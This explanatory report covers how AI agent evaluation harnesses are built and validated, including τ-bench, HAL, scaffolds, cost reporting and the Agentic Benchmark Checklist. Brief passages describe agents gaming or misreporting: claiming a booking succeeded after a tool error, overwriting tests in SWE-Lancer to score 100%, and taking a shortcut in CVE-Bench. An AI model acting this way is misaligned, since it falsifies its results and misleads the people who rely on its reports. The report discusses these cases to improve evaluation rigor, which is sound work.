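# Evaluation harnesses for AI agents: how they are built, maintained and trusted

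## The parts of an agent evaluation harness

An evaluation harness for AI agents is software that runs an agent on a set of tasks, grades the results and combines the grades into a score. An agent here means a language model together with a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the tools, and the control loop that passes the model's output to the tools and the tools' results back to the model. Because an agent acts over many steps and changes its environment, a harness usually has to supply that environment, record what the agent does in it and check its final state, rather than only compare an answer with an answer key.

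Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of the terms in common use. A *task* is one test with defined inputs and success criteria. A *trial* is one attempt at a task. Harnesses often run several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run. The *environment* is whatever the agent can act on during a trial, such as files, programs, databases, websites or simulated people. The *transcript* (also called a log, trace or trajectory) is the full record of the trial, and the *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A *grader* decides whether the trial passed, usually by checking the agent's work against an *answer key*, which may be a reference answer, a target state, a test suite or a rubric. Many task authors also write a *reference solution*, a working solution that shows the task is possible.

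Some writers, including Anthropic, call the scaffold an "agent harness". This can cause confusion because the scaffold is part of what the evaluation harness tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, where the benchmark supplies tasks and solutions, the scaffold wraps the model, and the evaluation harness hosts the agent, tracks its calls to the model and handles the grading. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and changing the scaffold alone can change it substantially.

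### One trial from start to finish

*τ-bench* (tau-bench, short for tool-agent-user; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures how well customer-service agents follow a company's rules while they talk to a simulated customer of an online shop or an airline. The simulated airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In one example, a customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids that, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel the reservation and book a new one.

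The harness begins by loading the task. A τ-bench task has two parts, both hidden from the agent. The first is an instruction to the simulated customer, which sets out who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead. The second is the answer key, which lists the changes a correct agent would make to the database, including the flight numbers, payment method and number of bags. For the basic economy request, the key would hold one cancellation and one new booking. Yao and colleagues wanted each instruction to allow only one correct final database. If an instruction didn't state how the customer would pay, the customer might choose a credit card in one trial and a gift card in the next, and no single key would fit both. They therefore ran an agent on each draft instruction, reviewed what happened, and reworded the instruction until they were sure it was unambiguous.

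Then the harness resets the environment by restoring the database to its starting state. Otherwise the second trial would begin with the old reservation already gone. The harness also starts the customer, a second language model working from the hidden instruction. The customer's opening message is the first thing the agent receives.

Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* reprints the code that runs the agent. The code keeps a list of messages, which starts with an airline's policy document and a customer's opening message. At each step, it sends the whole list to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either a tool call or a message to the customer. If the reply contains several tool calls, the code carries out only the first. The environment then returns an observation, which is either the tool's result or the customer's next message. The code adds the model's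 reply and the observation to the list, then repeats the step.

The agent can access the database only through tools. It reads with tools such as `get_reservation_details` and `search_direct_flight`, and writes with tools such as `cancel_reservation` and `book_reservation`. The tools enforce some of the airline's rules, for example by returning an error if the agent tries to pay with a card that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. For example, the free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for.

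When the trial ends, the list of messages is the transcript. τ-bench's code also totals the cost of the agent's calls to the model. In the 2024 experiments, one attempt at a shop task cost about $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. In addition to the conversation, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include everything the agent received before it acted, and the errors and changes of state along the way. They also want it to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, since a grader can be wrong too.

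The harness also has to detect that the trial is over. In τ-bench the simulated customer ends it by sending a stop marker, and a cap of 30 agent actions ends it otherwise. Other harnesses stop when the agent declares that it has finished, when time runs out, or when the agent has spent its budget. An agent that has cancelled the old ticket and not yet booked the new one when it hits the cap has failed, however sensible its plan was. (The code that counts to 30 sits inside τ-bench's scaffold, so the scaffold does part of the harness's work. Kirgis and colleagues note that benchmarks often ship with their own scaffolds and that the boundaries blur in practice.)

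Now suppose that the agent's last message is "Your flight has been booked." Anthropic uses this very sentence to separate the transcript from the outcome. The sentence is text that the model produced. The reservation is an entry in the database, and it exists only if the agent called the booking tool and the call succeeded. The two can come apart in several ways:

- The agent never called the tool.
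- The agent called it, got an error and reported success anyway.
- The agent booked the wrong date.
- The agent booked the right flight and left the old reservation in place, so that the customer now holds two tickets.

A grader that compares the final database with the target fails all four trials, which would all pass if the grader searched the transcript for the sentence instead.

τ-bench grades by the second method and adds a check on what the agent told the customer. The formula is

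$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information that the customer needed. In one of the shop tasks, that means two dollar amounts which must appear in the agent's replies. Since the formula multiplies the two, a trial passes only if both are 1. The wording of the conversation can vary freely.

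Yao and colleagues concede that a trial can score 1 without being a success. The agent might break the policy by canceling and rebooking without asking the customer to confirm, but still leave the same database as a correct trial would. This is a *false pass*, a failed trial that the grader passes. A *false fail* is a successful trial that the grader rejects.

The database comparison is a *programmed* grader, which is code that checks fixed conditions on, for example, a database entry, a test result or a string of text. A *model* grader is a language model that grades the transcript or the outcome against written criteria, and it could check for the missing confirmation. A *human* grader is a person, often an expert in the field, who judges the trial. Human verdicts can also show whether a model grader is reliable. One task can use several graders, which can fail in different ways, and the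 harness may require all of them to pass or combine their scores by weight.

Finally, the harness combines the results of individual trials into overall scores. For their main results, Yao and colleagues ran at least three trials of each task and averaged the rewards. The best of the 12 models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 35.2% on the airline tasks. An average doesn't show whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time, so τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* trials of a task succeed, alongside the older pass@k, the chance that at least one does.

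### Capability and regression evaluations

The same harness can run both capability and regression evaluations, but a good score differs between them. A *capability* evaluation measures what an agent can do. Anthropic advises starting with tasks that the agent mostly fails, because a low pass rate leaves room to see improvement. A 35% score on a set of hard new tasks is therefore not in itself a cause for alarm. A *regression* evaluation checks that an agent can still do what it did before, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. If an airline's agent has handled basic economy requests correctly for months and starts to fail them after someone edits its prompt, the edit is the likely cause.

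Anthropic describes capability tasks that "graduate" into a regression suite once the agent passes them reliably. The category of a set of tasks therefore depends on the agent as much as on the tasks. For example, the airline's 50 tasks were a capability evaluation for GPT-4o and could be a regression suite for a much stronger agent.

Public benchmarks drift the same way, which is less welcome because people use them to tell leading agents apart. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report that the best agent passed all 39 tasks of a corrected benchmark and the next four tied at 97.4%, each failing one task. They argue for keeping such a benchmark instead of retiring it for a harder one, as is usual, because agents with indistinguishable accuracy still differed in cost and in consistency from run to run.

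### From question lists to shared frameworks

According to Anthropic, earlier language models were tested mainly with single-turn evaluations, which consist of a prompt, a response and some grading logic. A harness for such tests needs little more than a table of questions and expected answers.

Several benchmarks from 2023, including AgentBench, WebArena and SWE-bench, gave models an environment to act in. WebArena gave agents tasks on websites and, for tasks that change data, checked the site's records for the result, such as whether an order existed. SWE-bench used problems that programmers had reported and later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. All three gave the agent its full instructions at the start. In June 2024, τ-bench added a simulated customer who reveals information gradually.

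Two more benchmarks followed that year. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had screened. In each task, the agent must fix a reported problem so that tests it cannot see will pass. Announcements of new models routinely included SWE-bench Verified scores until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave faulty tests and leaked answers as reasons to stop reporting them. *CORE-Bench* (2024), from September, tests whether an agent can rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. Nadgir and colleagues corrected its hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard.

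Each of these benchmarks had its own harness. CORE-Bench's harness ran every task in a separate virtual machine. The SWE-bench team worked with OpenAI to rebuild its harness around containers, which are sealed packages of software that behave the same on any computer. Anyone testing one agent on four benchmarks had to connect it to four different harnesses.

Shared frameworks remove much of that work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, released the open-source framework *Inspect* in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answers (a bare model or a full agent) and a "scorer" that grades them. The same few lines of code can therefore describe a quiz or a task for an agent working in a sealed-off computer. Inspect now comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) runs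 agents on several benchmarks through common infrastructure, and on CORE-Bench Hard it used both the benchmark's own scaffold and a general-purpose one.

Harbor grew out of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark first released in May 2025 that tests agents on complete jobs at a computer's command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source code. Its developers found people using it to write private evaluations, tune prompts and train models, so they rebuilt its harness as a general tool. Merrill and Shaw released Harbor that November together with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder and more carefully checked set of tasks (*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, 2025). *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 as having an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution. Harbor can run many trials in parallel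 on rented cloud computers, which matters because a single trial may take many turns and each command takes time.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shop and the airline from its predecessor and adds a telephone company. In the telephone company tasks, both the agent and the simulated customer have tools, and the agent must talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode.

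The frameworks do not share a vocabulary. The most confusing term is "task", which means a single test in Harbor but the combination of dataset, solver and scorer in Inspect.

| Part | τ-bench | Inspect | Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | task instance | sample | task |
| Set of tests | domain | dataset | dataset |
| Scaffold | tool-calling loop | solver | agent |
| Environment | databases and simulated customer | sandbox | container |
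| Grader | database comparison and text search | scorer | test script |

### Who uses the scores

Developers use scores first to find out whether a change to an agent helped and whether a new model is worth adopting, but they also publish them. Kirgis and colleagues observe that benchmark scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment. Nadgir and colleagues call benchmarks the standard tool for comparing vendors, so buyers are likely to encounter them when choosing a vendor.

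Safety teams use the same scores to look for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench Verified as one of several measures in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking such capabilities, where a high score counts as a warning. Buyers are hurt most by false passes, which make a weak agent look dependable, while safety teams have more to fear from false fails, which can hide an ability the agent has.

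Government institutes run their own evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues drew examples of evaluation failures from reports by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Regulators rely on evaluations by developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using standardised protocols.

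## How testing an agent differs from benchmarking a model

MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of professional knowledge, is a typical model benchmark, and the model often doesn't have to write anything. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the software shows the model a question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and the other letters. This takes little compute and is repeatable, and the model's answer to one question doesn't affect the next. Agent evaluations lack most of these advantages.

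### What changes when a model acts

An agent's score depends on its model, its scaffold and its budget, which is a limit on time, steps, money or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found that the scaffold Aider gives the model no tools, while SWE-agent gives it 35. Some scaffolds resend the full history at every step and others condense it. The same model therefore sees different information and can take different actions depending on the scaffold.

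An agent's actions change the conditions for its later steps. If an airline agent cancels a reservation, its later searches run on a database without that reservation. The computer running the test can also affect the score. Anthropic found that changing only the hardware settings moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points.

A programmer can fix a bug in many ways, whereas a multiple-choice question has one right answer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the same coding agents twice on the same hard tasks and compared which files each trial edited. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the average was 0.80. Harnesses usually check the outcome because a grader that required one particular sequence of edits would reject correct fixes.

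An agent's errors carry forward from one step to the next. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, every step has to be right, and the agent can't undo a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$ of such tasks, and one at 98% finishes only 36%. Real agents do better because they notice and repair mistakes. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), agents working on two science benchmarks almost never got through a trial without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task. Those that repaired an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, though some of that is probably because easier tasks are also easier to recover on. An agent evaluation measures recovery, which a list of separate questions barely tests.

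Small differences between runs grow in the same way, since one different command early on can change the rest of the trial. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), cited by Liu and Han, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, across ten reruns of each unchanged agent. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model's output most repeatable.

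Each run can also be expensive. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) puts a typical task at tens or hundreds of tool calls. HAL's average cost for one pass through a benchmark ranged from $13 to over $450, and its team skipped one pairing of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Faced with such costs, evaluators tend to run each agent once on a subset of the tasks, which makes the variation just described hard to see.

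### What HAL measured

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built HAL because published agent scores were hard to compare. Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had earlier results for four or more of the models they were interested in, all run with the same scaffold.

HAL connects to an agent through a single Python function that receives a task and returns a response. The harness can run that function on the researcher's own computer, in a container, or on hundreds of rented virtual machines at once, which cut evaluations from weeks to hours. It logs every call to a model and adds up the tokens and the cost. The team ran 21,730 trials with nine models on benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The total came to about $40,000, or a little under $2 per trial. (Researchers later found errors in some of the scores.)

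The choice of scaffold often affected the results. On CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark's own scaffold beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons, and on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a specialised scaffold won 11 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The choice between these two scaffolds therefore affected which company's models appeared better at using the web.

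In HAL's best-known cost example, SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 to run on Online Mind2Web and Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, though their accuracies were two points apart. The two agents differ in both model and scaffold, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to either one alone.

### How far a scaffold moves the score

Several studies report that changing the scaffold can greatly change an agent's score. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench and compared OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, with the benchmark's reference scaffold, Terminus-2, on version 2.1. GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and GPT 5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's average reward on 15 of τ-bench's shop tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400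 when only the scaffold changed.

That second result amounts to four tasks. When the same study reran one of its agents unchanged, two of the 15 tasks flipped from fail to pass. Most scaffold comparisons don't include such a rerun, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from variation between runs.

To study this problem, Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed and counted *flips*, meaning tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also flipped 13%, and switching the model flipped 26%. No scaffold reliably passed particular tasks that another failed. Where two scaffolds got different results on a task in both rounds,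 the same scaffold passed both times in 5 cases and the passing scaffold changed in 7.

Equal flip rates don't prove that the scaffold is irrelevant, because flips from a rerun should roughly cancel, while flips from a change of scaffold could all go one way. Forty-five tasks are too few to check this well. Liu and Han calculate that a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. On their larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve comparisons of two scaffolds on the same model showed differences within 5 points, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

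In one exception, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with a Qwen model, apparently because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Thirty-four trials ended that way, and all but one failed. In another, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much the same pattern with three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in results, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task, but one model still scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold.

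The 20- and 30-point gaps that Buchanan and colleagues found were mostly due to time limits. When they extended Terminal-Bench's limits to 32 times the standard, the gap closed for GPT 5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT 5.4 mini. With these models, Terminus-2 trailed more because it was slow than because it was less capable. Timeouts ended over half of all failed trials in their data. In Liu and Han's experiment, by contrast, giving OpenCode a longer limit on the hard tasks removed every timeout but changed the number of passes by only one.

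Some large score gaps come from poor connections between scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, a difference due to the adapter.

How well scaffolds agree on the ranking of models also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates this agreement, with 1 as full agreement, at 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for Online Mind2Web. Both estimates are imprecise, but their 95% intervals don't overlap. A plausible reason for the difference is that coding scaffolds all give the model a command line, whereas web scaffolds differ in how they show it the page. Liu and Han's reassuring result covers mature scaffolds on code repair, with smaller checks on spreadsheets and data analysis, so it shouldn't be extended to web browsing.

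### Time, steps and effort

If a longer time limit can close a 20-point gap, the limit is part of the test, and an entrant who changes it is taking a different test. A notice from Terminal-Bench (2025) reports that a company called OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the top score but had altered the time limits. The maintainers believed this was an honest mistake and replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted.

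A time limit can cut an agent off, but it can also affect how long the agent chooses to work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the instructions state how much time the agent has. Claude Opus 5.5 worked longer on every task tested when the stated limit was longer, while GLM-5.3 worked the same number of hours whether it had eight or sixteen. A longer limit therefore helps some models more than others, even when none of them runs out of time.

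A step limit can change the conclusion a tester draws about a scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) asked models to write a missing method in Django, a widely used web framework. One 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.6 when it received the file directly with no scaffold. With a scaffold that required it to navigate the project, it scored 39.6 in ten steps and 63.5 in 75. A tester who tried only ten steps would conclude that the scaffold greatly reduces the model's performance. Yet for a smaller model of the same family, the ten-step scaffold raised the score from 5.9 to 24.5.

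HAL's abstract reports that raising *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The detailed results are weaker, with accuracy equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. At least half would be expected to come out that way if effort made no difference. The data support the claim that extra thinking did not reliably improve accuracy on these benchmarks in 2025, but they don't show that it reduced accuracy.

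### Reporting cost beside accuracy

Before they built HAL, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that evaluations should report cost. Developers can raise an agent's accuracy by spending more to run it. A scaffold that makes fifty attempts and submits the one that passes its own checks will usually outscore a scaffold that tries once, even if both use the same model. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone rewards this spending, and readers may mistake the higher score for evidence of a better design.

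The usual remedy is to plot accuracy against cost and mark the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The most expensive model HAL tested reached the frontier on only one of nine benchmarks. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost, so many buyers would choose o4-mini. The practice has since spread to commercial benchmarks such as Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which plots each model's coding score against its average cost per trial.

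Scaffolds with similar pass rates can also differ widely in token use and cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three scaffolds on two models and found pass rates 0 to 8 points apart, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Liu and Han traced where such tokens go. An agent resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history to the model at every step, and the fixed part alone is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With one GLM model, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in pass rate for the extra money. A scaffold with a smaller fixed part doesn't always use fewer tokens, though. With one DeepSeek model, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps compared with Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens of any scaffold because its history kept growing.

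Dollar figures become outdated quickly. HAL notes that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, and that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one benchmark when cost was measured in dollars and for three when it was measured in tokens. Publishing token counts lets readers apply current prices. Average cost should include failed trials. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the median failure produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median success, because failing agents kept going.

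### What benchmark papers disclose

Scaffold, budget and cost can each change what a score means, so a reader needs to know them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both and still couldn't decide which to cite.

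Researchers scored twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, giving each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it reported each of five kinds of information: the version and subset of the benchmark used, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the agents, and none identified its environment precisely enough for someone else to be sure of using the same one.

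In this pilot study, one auditor read each paper once, and the study says a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. Most of the papers are old, so they show what benchmark authors disclosed at launch, which may differ from what developers disclose in 2026. The sample didn't include τ-bench, which did publish its costs.

The comparison between the two groups also has problems. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold category, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, lowers the agent average. Their table implies the opposite, since the agent average falls to about 0.36 without that category. The cost scores also look inconsistent. One static benchmark got full marks for reporting the computing used in *training*, while SWE-bench got zero although its paper reports the same kind of figure. Without both categories, the averages are 0.48 for agent benchmarks and 0.71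 for static ones, so a gap remains, but twelve papers are too few to establish how general it is.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sceptic could reply that static benchmarks have always depended on their set-up. El Filali and Bedar give several examples. Scores shift with how the software splits text into tokens, and a model can fail badly if the prompt doesn't follow the format it saw in training. If the software accepts only a bare "B", it marks "The answer is B" as wrong even when B is correct. A prompt template with an answer parser is in effect a small scaffold, and a cap on answer length is a budget.

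Scores on static benchmarks, like those on agent tests, vary from run to run when the model writes free-form answers. A bad prompt format can also lower a score more than switching between two good coding scaffolds does. Disclosing the setup and repeating runs are good practice for both kinds of test.

The objection doesn't apply to the feedback between the agent and its environment, however. When a model answers a list of questions, its reply never changes the next question. If the parser is faulty, the evaluator can fix it and score the saved replies again. Rescoring can't correct for a faulty scaffold, because a different tool result at step 5 would have led to a different step 6, which the transcript doesn't contain. At best, a saved trial can substitute for a shorter one. In an exploratory comparison, OWE-Bench found that work from runs given half the time scored about the same as snapshots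 taken halfway through full-length runs. To learn what an agent would have done with more time or another tool, the evaluator has to run new trials.

### One common scaffold or each developer's own

Leaderboards differ in which agent scaffolds they run models in. The top three entries on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a leaderboard the company has since archived, all ran in Terminus-2. Terminal-Bench-Science, a newer benchmark from the Terminal-Bench team, lists Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and Grok in Grok Build.

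Running models in the same scaffold makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the model, and there is some evidence that this measures models fairly. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 98 runs from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, covering 26 models and 18 scaffolds. Its estimates of each model's strength, made without any Terminus-2 runs, were close to the models' performance in Terminus-2. In a separate set of 143 runs, predicting a held-out score from the average of the model's other runs gave an average error of 4.9 points. Accounting for the scaffold too only reduced the error to 4.1 points.

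But a common scaffold can suit some models better than others. GPT 5.4 mini lost 30 points in Terminus-2 under the standard time limits. Training can also make a model dependent on its scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models trained on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

Letting developers choose the scaffold avoids that handicap and tests something close to the product that customers use. But the score then reflects both the quality of the model and the effort put into the scaffold, and not every developer gets the same treatment. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. GLM's developer sells its own scaffold and advertises a gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code. That gain is far too small to explain the 22-point gap between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.

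The choice of scaffold should depend on the claim being tested. A buyer wants to know how the product performs, and a safety team wants to know the most a model can do, so both should use the strongest scaffold available for each model. Testing a claim that one *model* is better than another requires a common scaffold, and preferably more than one, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends, with time limits loose enough that speed doesn't decide the result. An evaluator who can do only one extra run should repeat the original before trying a second scaffold, because otherwise they can't tell whether the second scaffold changed anything.

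## Writing the tasks

A good scaffold and repeated runs can't correct a faulty task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines *task validity* as the condition that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A task fails this condition if a shortcut lets an agent pass without the ability, or if a missing or contradictory instruction makes a capable agent fail. The matching condition for graders, *outcome validity*, is that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.

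### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they published in July 2025. They reviewed 17 agent benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies had used to present new models. From this review they wrote items on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They then scored ten of the benchmarks 1 or 0 on each item. Seven had a flaw in task validity, seven had a flaw in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

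Several of the ten benchmarks have not appeared earlier in this report. GAIA consists of questions that a general assistant might get, and BIRD requires database queries. MLE-bench reuses machine-learning competitions, SWE-Lancer reuses freelance programming jobs, and KernelBench requires fast code for graphics processors. OSWorld tests agents on a desktop computer, and Cybench tests them on security challenges. The table shows which benchmarks failed each of the ten items on task validity.

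| What the benchmark should do | Benchmarks that failed |
|---|---|
| State the versions of the tools | GAIA, KernelBench, MLE-bench |
| Keep outside services available and manage their rate limits | GAIA, WebArena |
| Detect a failed service and stop the run | GAIA, WebArena |
| Clear leftover data between tasks | BIRD |
| Keep the answers out of the agent's reach | KernelBench, SWE-Lancer |
| Freeze the environment at release | OSWorld |
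| Verify the answer key | BIRD, WebArena |
| Verify that each task is clear and solvable | BIRD, WebArena |
| Supply a program that solves every task | BIRD, GAIA, OSWorld, WebArena |
| Investigate odd results in pilot runs | SWE-Lancer, WebArena |

Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench passed all ten items.

A failed item often means that a safeguard is missing, though the task may still be sound. Failing the item on tool versions is probably the least serious. Cybench passed it because its agents can look up the versions themselves, and agents with a command line can often do the same on other benchmarks. The results on outside services are worse than they look, because the eight benchmarks that passed those two items used no outside services, and the two that did use them failed.

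Some of the flaws had large effects. OSWorld relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. This lowered one agent's measured success in that section by 28 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

The checklist can also miss a flaw or put it in the wrong category. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Yet their table gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and counts the flaw under outcome validity. WebArena lost a point for task validity over the same kind of flaw. The checklist is therefore more useful for deciding what to inspect than for ranking benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks may also have changed since 2025.

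Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. One task was to make an application contact a forbidden server. In pilot runs, agents passed this task so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that the agents could contact the server directly, without going through the application. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

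### From a claim to an instruction

A task's validity depends on the ability it is meant to test, so a task writer has to start with the claim the score should support. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review startup that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model's gains were on longer, more complex jobs. Qodo then built a new evaluation for agents. Its old tests may have been valid for single-attempt coding, but they couldn't support a claim about agents.

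Anthropic recommends that teams building their own agent start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Good sources include bug reports, customer complaints and the checks developers already do by hand before a release. A small set is enough early on because each change to a new agent tends to have a large effect. A mature agent needs more and harder tasks to reveal smaller effects.

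The instruction should state everything the grader will check. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, though the tests checked only one path. An agent could write a correct script, save it somewhere else and fail. A subtler example is a BIRD question that asks for details of "the country with the smallest population". If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, but the harness accepts only the result its stored query returns.

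METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had a similar problem with thresholds. According to Anthropic, several METR tasks asked agents to optimise to a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. An agent told to reach 90 would fail if it stopped there and pass if it continued to 93. Anthropic reports that this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions and gave better scores to models that ignored the stated goal. Such a fault is worse than one that lowers every score equally, because it can cause the wrong model to rank higher.

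A task can state every requirement and still be difficult. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, gives the agent a published paper with its code and data and requires it to produce a follow-up paper. The instruction includes every condition that the graders will apply, so the difficulty lies in doing the research. A task writer can likewise state the file path, the units and the threshold without revealing the method.

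Anthropic suggests looking for ambiguities the writer missed by asking whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a trial, and whether they could pass the task themselves. Some benchmark teams use much larger reviews. For *AgencyBench* (2026), 20 experts wrote 138 tasks, and a separate panel of four reviewed every task and sent it back for revision if any reviewer disagreed. Unanimous approval doesn't test quite the same thing, since two reviewers can approve the same wording and still grade a borderline trial differently.

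*OfficeTown* (2026) gives some idea of how much expert review can change a benchmark. Its developers asked 71 experts from eight professional fields to look for problems such as missing inputs, leaked answers and unnecessary restrictions. The review records cover 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 grading criteria. The experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, or about one for every eight criteria. The final benchmark has 406 tasks.

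### Reference solutions and control submissions

A reference solution tests the grader as well as the task, since the grader should accept it. It has to run in the same environment and be graded the same way as an agent's work, so that it can reveal a missing software package or an error in the answer key. It should also run more than once, because results can vary between runs. When Anthropic looked into low scores on CORE-Bench, it found, among other faults, tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly.

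But a reference solution can't replace independent review. It can pass even when the task is badly specified, because its author usually knows what the grader expects. If a Terminal-Bench instruction left out the path where the tests look for a script, the task's author would still save the script there. A second expert who sees only the instruction is much more likely to notice the omission.

*Control submissions* test the grader with work whose correct verdict is already known. A correct submission should pass, while an empty one and a plausible but wrong one should fail. Steunebrink (2026) recommends them as a quality check in *How to Create a Benchmark*. They take little effort, but when Zhu and colleagues scored ten benchmarks, nine had reported no score for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. A do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, higher than GPT-4o's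 35.2%.

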